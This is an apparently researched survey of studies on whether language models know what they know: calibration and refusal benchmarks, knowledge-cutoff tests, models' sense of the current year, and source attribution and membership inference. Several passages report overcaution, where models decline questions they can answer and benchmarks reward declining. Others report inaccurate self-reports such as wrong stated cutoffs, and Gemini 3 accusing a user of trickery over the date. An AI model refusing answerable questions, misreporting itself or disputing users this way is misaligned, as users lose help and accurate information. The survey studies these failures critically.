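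A high EHQ doesn't require a model to know much about itself, because the score favours caution. Apart from calibration, declining a question earns 0.75 of a point and a flat correct answer earns 0.45, so a model gains by refusing to state an obscure fact it knows. The models did know some of these facts, giving flat correct answers to 23.6% of the obscure questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, scores well above DeepSeek V4, perhaps because it declines more often. The test has no ordinary questions to match those on invented entities, later events or obscure facts, so it would not detect excessive refusals on these topics.

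The document questions do have such a control. Şenol and colleagues put the missing value back into some of the documents and asked again. Among 3,624 usable pairs, the models declined or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there. This is good evidence that the models detected the missing values. But detecting them requires reading the context window, which is a different task from judging what the weights contain. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented entities and first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented entities and eleventh on documents. A company choosing an assistant to answer questions from its own files would therefore need to test it on document questions.

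The program that sorted the responses was also unreliable. Two people independently classified 560 of the responses and agreed closely (kappa 0.913, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the program agreed much less with the final human labels (0.414). It missed many responses in which a model declined to answer or hedged, and it missed more of these from other models than from Claude models. This exaggerated Claude's lead, although the same four Claude models still took the top four places under the human labels.

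Confidence reports were also hard to interpret when a model declined to answer. The prompt told models to report 0 if they had given no answer, but they did so after 6.9% to 79.6% of refusals, depending on the model. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet often reported around 95% instead, perhaps because they were confident in the decision to decline. The calibration score therefore excludes refusals. The same ambiguity arises whenever someone asks a model how sure it is after it has said "I don't know."

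*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the two-conversation design. Its knowledge-boundary task uses 453 expert-level questions, 198 from the hardest part of GPQA and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam. The model answers each question in one dialogue. In a separate dialogue, it replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it can answer that question correctly. The researchers repeat this five times per question, and the score is the share of cases in which the model's prediction matches whether its answer was correct.

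That score is hard to interpret on its own. Flipping a coin for each "Yes" or "No" would give 50% however many answers were right, although Li and colleagues list a random baseline of 20.2%. On questions this hard, a model can score far higher by always replying "No", which would give 80% if it answers 20% of the questions correctly. The invented models from earlier show a milder version of the problem. The cautious, original and bold models would score 78%, 80% and 83%, although they have the same AUROC.

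Li and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025, and combined the knowledge-boundary task with three others into a "self-awareness" score. The other tasks test whether a model can recognise its own writing, identify what a piece of software can't do, and state the same preferences consistently. They report that even their lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model on self-awareness by 50.6%. However, they gave people an automatic 100% for recognising their own writing, because everyone in a pilot had scored 100%, and they didn't give people two of the other three tasks. The knowledge judgment was therefore the only part of self-awareness they measured in the full human groups, using just 15 questions.

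### Predicting what someone will remember

Psychologists also ask people to make judgments of learning, which are predictions, made while still studying, of what they will remember later. Huff and Ulakci (2024), in *Judgment of Learning*, used sentences that mislead the reader, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". Each followed a sentence that fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or one that did not ("Bill likes to play golf").

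In the experiment, 78 people read 22 such pairs and rated from 1 to 10 how memorable each misleading sentence was. They then had to pick out those 22 sentences from a list of 44. People were more likely to recognise sentences with higher ratings. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o gave 100 ratings for each pair, but Huff and Ulakci found no significant link between those ratings and which sentences people recognised.

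They conclude that judging one's learning sentence by sentence is "a uniquely human ability". The experiment can't support that, because the models never took a memory test. The people predicted their own memory, while the models predicted the memory of 78 strangers, whose results might have been affected by distraction or personal associations. Jameson and colleagues found that people predict others' memory less well than their own, so a fairer comparison would have asked people to predict the strangers' results too.

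The conclusion is also stronger than the statistics support, because they don't show that the models' ratings were less informative than people's. For the fitting sentences, the slope linking ratings to recognition was 0.167 for people and 0.045 for GPT-4o. The 95% interval for GPT-4o ran from −0.159 to 0.248, which included both zero and the human value. The same was true of all three models in both conditions.

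It is unclear how to run the experiment on a model's own memory, because a model can look up whatever is in its context window and loses the rest. The closest equivalent would be to ask a model which sentences it expects to reproduce after fine-tuning on them, then fine-tune and test it. Liu and colleagues describe GPT models as largely failing to predict their own later memory performance, but their study is not evidence for that claim.

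### Whether thinking first helps

Writing out reasoning before deciding whether to answer may help a model notice a gap in its knowledge, but it also lets the model build a convincing case for a wrong answer. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult questions. The models either had to answer every question, were free to decline, or first had to consider their confidence, the effort required, their ability, or all three.

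The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the questions that each model chose to answer.

| Model | Must answer | May decline | Considers effort first | Considers all three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
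| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Declining questions at random would leave these percentages about the same. Claude's rose from 28.2% to 39.4% when it considered effort, so it declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. It is harder to tell whether considering effort made Claude a better judge or just more cautious, because more caution alone would also raise the percentage.

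Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that Claude's F1 score for declining rose from 0.323 to 0.594 when it considered effort. This rise alone doesn't show that Claude got better at recognizing which questions it can answer. Claude fails these questions 71.8% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.84 by declining all of them. To test for improvement, one would need to compare the conditions at the same number of refusals.

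Gemini 3.0 Flash declined almost none of the questions it would have failed. Yet its ratings before answering helped predict its results, and they were more informative when they took effort or ability into account. This is a clearer case of the split between monitoring and control, because the model still answered even though its own ratings contained information about how it would do.

In the main experiments, the models rated themselves from 1 to 10 after answering. Their ratings of effort and ability generally predicted failure better than their ratings of confidence, with low effort treated as a sign of likely success. In a smaller comparison of four models, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the confidence ratings, but a plain rating of ability or effort predicted failure about as well or better. For GPT 5.2 mini, the ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.88 for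 confidence when the model broke the problem into steps and rated its confidence in each.

Ratings of effort and ability seem to carry some information about the particular model, beyond how difficult a task looks. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and both kinds of rating mostly remained useful after Bhattacharyya and colleagues adjusted for an outside estimate of difficulty. The researchers don't claim that the ratings come from introspection.

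Models trained to reason at length before replying don't show a consistent advantage either. On the broad self-awareness score in AwarenessBench, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 56.3 and the chat version 32.8, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.3 with reasoning and 65.9 without it. These scores include the tasks on writing, software limits and preferences, so they are only weak evidence about knowledge judgments. EHQ-3000 provides no evidence about the effect of reasoning because it excludes any response that used it.

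### From single questions to longer tasks

Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted their 38 tasks by the kind of thinking required and found that failures were easier to predict on tasks that mainly involved recalling or recognising something than on tasks with several steps of reasoning. Confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on recall tasks, while effort was the best predictor on most others. Among the reasoning tasks, failures were easier to predict on the easier ones.

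Each of these tasks still called for a single response, whereas developers now ask agents to do work that may take hours, require tools and involve problems nobody could foresee. Forecasts could get worse as tasks get longer, because small errors about each step compound. If a task has 20 steps and the model has a 95% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A model that believed it had a 99% chance at each step would forecast about 82%, so an error of four percentage points per step would become an error of about 46 points for the whole task.

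The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ruins the task. Real agents can notice a failed test and try again. This raises their chance of success but makes it harder to forecast, because the forecast depends on how well the agent will detect its own mistakes. A good AUROC on trivia questions is therefore not enough reason to trust an agent's estimate that it can finish a week's work. Testing such estimates would require collecting them before many long tasks and checking how often the agent finished.

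## Tests of whether models know where their knowledge stops in time

Without tools, a model's knowledge stops at some point in the past. Users often want to know when, and four different dates can serve as the answer.

A model's stated cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of the training data, if the developer publishes one. The measured cutoff is the date after which the model's accuracy on questions about dated facts falls towards chance. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked for its cutoff. A fourth date is the one after which the model's claims to know fade out when it is asked whether it knows individual facts. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these dates for four models from 2024 and 2025, using facts about the US economy.

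| Model | Stated | Measured | Self-reported | Claims fade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None published | Jul–Sep 2024 | Jul 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Jan–Mar 2023 | Oct 2023 | Apr–Jun 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Apr–Jun 2021 | Dec 2023 | Jan–Mar 2023 |

GPT-5's four dates are close together, while Llama's span two and a half years. A user who asked Llama for its cutoff would therefore have expected accurate answers about two years of economic data on which it did little better than guessing.

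### Why different subjects end at different dates

A training set draws on many sources, and they don't all end on the same date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, to estimate these dates. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p_t*), where *p_t* is the probability the model gave to token *t*. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20.

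"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" (Cheng et al., 2024) tested models on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. It defines a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions the model predicts best. For Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, this was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019.

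The training data were public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from general web crawls, which pick up many old pages even when the crawl is new. Developers' filters for removing duplicates miss copies that differ in a citation number or a few spaces. The developers of another model, FalconRW, left out wikipedia.org, but the model still best predicted versions from around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

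Repetition also explains why Pythia's date was so clear. Its data contained the March 2020 copy three times, and a version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier and less distinct effective cutoff. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a post by Ai2, the institute that makes the open model OLMo, Marone says the team also analysed some closed models but couldn't verify those results.

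A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 can still know later facts. RedPajama may well have learned some facts from 2022 while most of its training text about a subject was older. The danger is that it will give the older information instead of the newer. Cheng and colleagues imagine someone who asks for tax advice and gets the 2022 rules from a model with a stated cutoff in 2023.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions drawn from news published between 2021 and 2025. They chose questions that would have been very hard to answer before the event, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped.

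Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, which fits its stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 declined in two steps, averaging 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 does not reflect the earlier decline. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained mainly on data up to early 2023 and given a smaller update later.

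That explanation is doubtful because the results show a drop in late February 2023 for 11 models from nine developers, which are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training with the same week's news. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web text that all the companies use may become sparser.

Refusals complicate the measurement too. Models were instructed to write "I don't know" when they didn't know, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions after its last drop. A model that has learned to decline questions about recent events would appear to lose its knowledge at the date it starts refusing, even if it still knows the answers. GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% after its drop and mostly gave wrong answers instead.

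The self-reported cutoffs were often less accurate than the stated ones. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, although its scores held up until September 2023 and Pęzik and colleagues list its stated cutoff as July 2024. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an older model once used in ChatGPT, so GPT-OSS-120B may have been repeating text about ChatGPT from its training data. Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early.

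GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, both gave the exact cutoff date that their developers publish. The developers could have included that date in post-training or in a system prompt, so these answers aren't evidence that either model can detect where its knowledge ends. Llama gave December 2023, even though its answers to the news questions got worse for events from February 2023 onward, and again from September.

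### Checking claims against answers, fact by fact

In a backtest, researchers try out a forecasting method on past events. A language model may have been trained on text about those events, in which case its "forecasts" are partly memories. Some researchers try to prevent this by asking the model what it knows, or by telling it to answer as if it were an earlier date. Qian and colleagues built a benchmark called FinDendro to check these precautions, and it came out in October 2026.

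FinDendro has 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. They are 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is the value published at the time, without later revisions.

The model receives four separate prompts for each fact. For US inflation in June 2023, the value question offers only 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The Recall question offers each value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess by someone who doesn't know, so each choice includes both an answer and a claim about whether the model knows it. The Predict question has the same format but asks for a prediction. The fourth prompt is the Predict question with an instruction to answer as if it were 31 May 2023.

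A model can get many of these facts right without remembering them. For 47% of the numerical facts, the option closest to the previous month's value is correct, so Qian and colleagues left those facts out of the accuracy score. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of the months, so they calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months and averaged the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" therefore scores one third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

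GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of them. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and on 61% of those it said it did not know. Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the leading models know more than they claim to.

The 76% and the 38% describe different sets of facts, because the claim rate covers all 2,226. The paper's breakdown of the controlled facts implies that GPT-5 claimed about 45% of them. The same calculation gives about 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was right on 54%, and about 29% for GPT-4o, which was right on 50%. So all three still claimed fewer facts than they got right, though by a smaller margin. Llama-3.3-70B claimed about 52% and was right on 43%.

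Lucky guesses account for part of the remaining difference. Suppose GPT-5 knew a share *k* of the facts and guessed the rest with a 27% chance of success. Then *k* + 0.27(1 − *k*) = 0.76, so *k* is about 0.67. Luck can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 was right on 75% of the disclaimed facts from before its measured cutoff but only 33% of those from after it.

A rough memory could explain more of it. The options are about one typical monthly change apart, so a model that remembers only the dollar's approximate value in a given spring can rule out some of them. It would be right to say it doesn't know the exact value, and it would still beat chance.

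Choosing from four values is also easier than producing one, a difference that Hart's feeling-of-knowing test depends on. In FinDendro, the gap between how often models answered correctly and how often they claimed to know the answer is widest when knowing the answer means remembering an exact number. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. For example, it correctly chose $55.51 as Intel's closing price in January 2021 but labelled the answer a guess. The two rates were much closer for all four models on interest-rate decisions, where the model only has to remember whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

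The comparison with Hart isn't exact, because GPT-5 could see the answer options when it claimed not to know the price. It could have recognised 55.51 among them. Asking for the price without giving options would help to settle whether such denials are wrong, but FinDendro uses only multiple-choice questions.

### Caution or poor judgement

A model can also deny knowing something because it interprets "know" strictly. The Recall question encourages this by telling the model to choose "I do not know" if it doesn't know. The wording matters. GPT-4o claimed to know 20% of the facts under Recall and 33% under Predict, and Llama claimed 48% and 63%.

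A cautious model should still disclaim mostly the facts it gets wrong. GPT-5's accuracy was 34 points higher on the facts it claimed to know than on those it disclaimed, but it could have produced much of that difference by disclaiming everything after its cutoff. Qian and colleagues therefore compared facts from the same period, using half-years from 2021 onward and five-year blocks before that. The average gap within periods was 18 points for GPT-5, 39 for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama-3.3-70B and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. All four gaps were reliably above zero, so the models' claims carry some information about individual facts.

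These gaps are a misleading comparison of how well the two models judge their own knowledge. GPT-4o's gap is twice as large as GPT-5's, but a model that gets nearly everything right will mostly be right even about facts it says it doesn't know, which leaves less room for a gap. AUROC accounts for this. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the paper's rounded percentages, for facts from before each model's measured cutoff.

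| Model | Claimed, right | Claimed, wrong | Disclaimed, right | Disclaimed, wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 569 | 30 | 383 | 127 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 307 | 63 | 205 | 350 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 310 | 167 | 335 | 297 | 0.56 |

By this measure, GPT-5 and GPT-4o were about equally good at predicting which answers they would get right. GPT-5 has more underclaims mainly because it gets more answers right. Both models can answer more questions than they claim to, and caution accounts for much of that gap. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims, by contrast, barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Lucky guesses probably lower all three figures somewhat, because a model that correctly disclaims knowledge of a fact will still pick the right option about a quarter of the time.

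GPT-5's claims to know a fact are therefore much more reliable than its denials. If someone tried to build a clean backtest by keeping only the facts that GPT-5 denied knowing, the test would still include 46% of the facts from before the model's cutoff, and GPT-5 would get three quarters of those right.

GPT-5 was much better at judging where its knowledge ends than at judging which earlier facts it has retained. It disclaimed knowledge of nearly all of the 231 controlled facts from after its measured cutoff. It could have done this just by comparing the date in each question with a cutoff its developer taught it.

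Llama-3.3-70B overclaimed instead. Its accuracy fell to around chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge of the next seven quarters. The length of such intervals depends on the accuracy threshold. Qian and colleagues date the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the halfway point between its 2015–2020 level and chance. When they set the threshold a third of the way between the two, GPT-4o's interval grew from one quarter to six, while Llama's stayed at six or seven.

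Llama's claims may have tracked its general knowledge of the world. They faded in the first quarter of 2023, when Llama-3.3-70B's scores also first dropped on the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues. A model trained on plenty of text about 2022 might treat any question about that year as familiar, including one about a monthly exchange rate it never learned. That would be a judgement by cues, like those of Koriat's students, but confirming it would require a test with both news and exchange-rate questions.

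### Which year a model takes it to be

A model that can identify when its data end must still estimate how long ago that was. In the Stanford University study *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for the current year in two places.

One test used verb tense to find which year models treat as the present. It gave them the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" or "will", then did the same for other years. The first year in which the past tense was less likely is the current year implied by the model's grammar. The models were also asked for the current year directly, with ten prompts such as a request for a story that opens with it, and the answers were averaged.

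In 13 models without post-training, the year implied by verb tense differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. Estimates from the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues were off by 2.71 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the perplexity method identifies the version of a text that a model matches best, which can be much older than the end of the data.

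Before post-training, the verb tenses used by the small model OLMo2-1B implied 2023, which was correct for its data. Its answers to the direct prompts varied widely and averaged 2011. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses, it stated 2023 every time.

Van Adrichem and colleagues moved every year in the fine-tuning examples forward by 200 years to find out where the stated year came from. The resulting model gave the year as 2223, but its verb tenses implied 2022. So the fine-tuning examples largely determined the year it gave, while its tenses still reflected pre-training.

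A system prompt has a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with a prompt that gave the year as 2023, then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the new year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses implied that year in only 1.7%. The year implied by its tenses always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Without this fine-tuning, the stated year matched the prompt in 50.7% of cases and the year implied by tense matched in 1.4%.

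The 1.7% figure isn't typical of all models. When the system prompt named a new year, Qwen3.5-27B always stated that year, and its tenses implied it in 53.3% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B also always stated the new year, but its tenses implied it in only 1.1% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, the tense-implied year matched the prompt more often than the stated year did (39.9% against 23.1%). The stated and tense-implied years can differ in all three model families, but the extent varies widely. The largest of these models is also small by the standards of commercial assistants.

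Van Adrichem and colleagues also separated the two years by editing OLMo2-1B's weights. When they changed the model's associations between years and tenses, the year implied by its use of tense moved to within six years of the target in all eight attempts, but the year it stated remained at 2022 or 2023. Their results suggest that a model has no single stored date that a developer could update. An assistant may therefore give today's date correctly but still write about last year as if it were in the future.

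### Telling a model to forget what came later

FinDendro's fourth prompt changes the date in a similar way, and it also affected what models claimed to know much more than their accuracy. Under the ordinary Predict question, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome for 39% of the facts. With the instruction to answer as of an earlier date, this fell to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to 0%, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims instead rose from 37% to 46%.

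GPT-5's denials here are not false statements about itself, because the prompt asked it to answer as it would have on 31 May 2023, when nobody knew June's inflation rate. But its predictions were more accurate than anyone could have made on that date. A forecaster who expected each figure to stay the same would get all the controlled numerical facts wrong, because the controls removed the cases where that works. Of the answers GPT-5 labelled as predictions, 82% were right for facts from before its measured cutoff, compared with 39% for facts from after it.

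Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried to make models set aside what they know about later events. They told DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o to act as if their knowledge ended at a given date. This worked for about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who is president of the United States, and about 70% of questions about words that have gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok".

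Telling a model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date worked for only 19.2% of questions in which a later event affects the answer without being mentioned. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should say the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, so it has to ignore both the pandemic and the resulting delay to 2021. Models trained to reason at length did better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of them, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3.

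Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that having the model first restate its cutoff in one short sentence helps. On questions like the one about the Olympics, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 64.6%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the share to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. It isn't clear why this didn't happen to DeepSeek-R1.

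Success rates differ greatly between the two studies. With the same instruction, and judged by whether its answer changed, GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of these questions in the new study but only 14.4% in the earlier one. Asai and colleagues had kept only the questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

Models may fail because they don't know when things happened, and Gao and colleagues suggest that missing dates in the training text may be partly to blame. Asai and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3.3-70B on 900 historical events for which it gave the correct year. They set a cutoff at or before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "No" 72% of the time with the plain instruction, and 89.5% of the time when it first restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant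 facts from before that date.

The remaining failures look like failures of control, in Nelson and Narens's terms, since the model had the date it needed and didn't act on it. The improvement is harder to interpret because "No" was the correct answer to every question with a cutoff, so a prompt that only made the model more inclined to say "No" would also have raised the score. Questions about events from before the cutoff would have detected this.

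*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models often rely on later knowledge even when given an explicit cutoff date. A surer way to prevent this is to train a model only on text from before the date. Qian and colleagues tested several such models, but the models were small and scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

### Models that dispute the date

Some models have refused to accept the date that a user gave them. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a November 2025 post in which Andrej Karpathy described Gemini 3 denying that it was 2025. He wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". The model later apologised, according to Digital Watch, and BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock".

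They also cite a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison, who had asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the main world events of December 2024. The model replied that this date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. Gemini 3's mistake was different because the year it rejected came after its pre-training data.

Gemini 3 could have known when its training data ended and still been wrong about the current year. Developers release models months after the data end, and people then use them for months or years. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, came out a year after its stated cutoff. A model without a clock should therefore assume that the present is later than anything it has read about, and a user who gives a later year is probably right. When the prompt had no date, OLMo2-1B after fine-tuning instead gave the last year of its training data as the current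 year.

Accepting the date doesn't completely solve the problem. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro often treated changes since its training as part of a giant hypothetical scenario. Asked who leads the Department of War, the new name for the US Department of Defense, the model gave a reasonable answer, but its reasoning, reproduced in the post, included the instruction to "frame the date as the present". According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but used a lot of time and tokens to get there. These are impressions from limited testing by one person who uses several models at work, and nobody has measured how often models do this.

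## Whether a model can tell what it has read

Few people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia could say where they learned it. Remembering a fact is different from remembering its source, and a language model can do the first without the second. Someone who asks an assistant whether it has read a certain novel is asking about its memory of the source, which it may lack even if it can describe the plot perfectly.

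Next-token prediction does little to teach a model its sources, since a paragraph about a shipwreck rarely ends with the name of the website it came from. All documents also change the same weights. If a thousand pages describe the shipwreck, they all push the weights towards the same facts, and nothing requires the model to keep each page's contribution separate.

A model can know a book well without having read it. Suppose a developer leaves a novel out of the training data but keeps the reviews, study guides and passages that readers quote online. The model could name the characters, explain the ending and recite the first line. It would fail mainly on details those sources leave out, such as what the family eats in chapter 11. A model that processed the whole novel once might remember less. If each model judged whether it had read the novel by how much it knew about it, both would be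 wrong.

Models that cite sources from memory often invent them. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models invented 86% or more of their references and misattributed 24% to 46% of the real ones. These rates come from older models, and they measure whether a reference exists and fits the claim, not whether the model learned the claim from that source.

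### Training with the source attached

Developers can add the missing source information to the training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 short documents about invented people. They put the document's identifier after every sentence, and each fact appeared in only one document. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite the identifier, and tested it on the other half.

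The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. Its first choice of document identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers. The identifiers contained letters from the surnames in the document, which could have helped the model guess. When Khalifa and colleagues used random eight-digit numbers instead, the model cited the right document less often (39.8%) but answered more questions correctly (95.9%). A version trained without identifiers still answered 80.9% correctly, so it had learned the facts without their sources.

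Repetition also affected the two kinds of memory differently. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations, which improved only when the model saw the same document several times with its sentences in a different order.

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, using each document's title as its identifier. They trained two Qwen-2.5 models on generated questions that linked titles to facts in both directions. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with only adding the title to the end of each document. GPT-4.1 gave better answers than these small models but less reliable citations.

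A title usually describes its document, so a model can often guess a plausible one from the topic alone. Some of the tests also counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim, even if the model had learned the claim elsewhere. The results show that training can teach a model to name a suitable source, which helps readers check facts, but they are weaker evidence that the model remembers where it learned a fact.

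### The diary experiment

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested whether a model can recall everything it has read about one person and then stop. They invented thousands of diarists and wrote one to eight numbered entries for each. Each entry listed one to eight details, such as "Time: Morning", and was a separate training document. After training, the model had to recall all of one person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, no extra ones and no wrong details.

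The researchers fine-tuned three families of older open models, OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5, with up to about 3 billion parameters. The number of diarists ranged from 1,000 to 64,000. The training data included every diary entry and 90% of the question-answer pairs. They used half of the remaining pairs to choose the best version of each model and the other half to test it. So the models had read the test diarists' entries but had never seen those entries put together as an answer.

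Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries. Larger OPT and Pythia models recalled the right number, and Flan-T5 models began to do so only when the training data covered more diarists. With 32,000 diarists, the 125-million-parameter OPT model answered 91.94% of the questions correctly, while the smallest Flan-T5 model answered 13.12% correctly.

Flan-T5's score is close to what a model would get if it remembered every entry but stopped at random. Such a model would be right 12.5% of the time, because the test had equal numbers of diarists with one, two and so on up to eight entries. When the researchers merged each person's entries into a single document, all the Flan-T5 models scored almost perfectly, which also suggests the difficulty was knowing when to stop.

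The successful models' decision to stop must have depended on something they had learned from each diarist's entries. Although 90% of the answers were in the training data, the models could not have succeeded by learning only a rule for stopping, because a rule that ignores the diarist, such as "stop after four entries", would be right only an eighth of the time.

But the model did not need to know the total. It could have written one entry, tried to recall the next, and stopped when it could recall no more. It could have learned this procedure from the worked examples, and some results are consistent with that. When the researchers began the answer with a diarist's second entry, OPT and Pythia models continued with the third and fourth. The 125-million-parameter OPT model also kept improving as the number of diarists rose to 64,000, which gave it more to memorise but also more examples of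 when to stop.

The numbered headings made this easier. If Tom wrote four entries, only the numbers 1 to 4 follow "Tom's Diary Entry" in the training documents, so next-token prediction directly rewards a model for learning that there is no fifth entry. Flan-T5 did not get this reward from the entries because the researchers gave it the whole heading, including the number, as input. This may be one reason it needed more data.

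Prato and colleagues conclude that the models know how much they know about these people. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on how much it has stored about someone, but not that the model could say "I have read four entries" before reciting them. A test of this could remove the numbers from the headings and ask for the total first. Documents on the web also aren't numbered by subject, and Prato and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to topics from pre-training.

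### Testing from outside

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her book can't reliably find out by asking the model. Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest test uses the model's average loss per token, which is low when the model predicts the text well. If the loss is below a threshold, the tester concludes that the text was in the training data.

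A model can have a low loss on a text because the text is easy, not only because it was trained on it, so stronger tests subtract the loss of a reference model that wasn't trained on the text. Other tests need only the model's replies. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that gives the model the beginning of a text, collects several continuations and measures how closely they match the real one.

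Such tests are hard to evaluate because few developers publish their training data. Researchers have often treated texts from before a model's cutoff as seen and later texts as unseen. But the two groups also differ in topic and style, so a classifier that never uses the model can sometimes tell them apart better than the published tests do.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by repeating part of a real model's training. OLMo 2 1B had a final pre-training stage of 50 billion tokens, and its developer, Ai2, had published the data and their order. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair would replace a small part of the original data. Ai2's own model, which was trained on the same data except for these replacements,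 served as the comparison.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, where one document from each pair was added to the training data once. Reading a document once raised the average log probability of its tokens by 0.0221 relative to its partner, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable on average. The added document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs, so the effect is real, but it is too small to identify most individual documents. Comparing each document with its partner caught only 3.8% of the added documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen ones. If 1 in 500 documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

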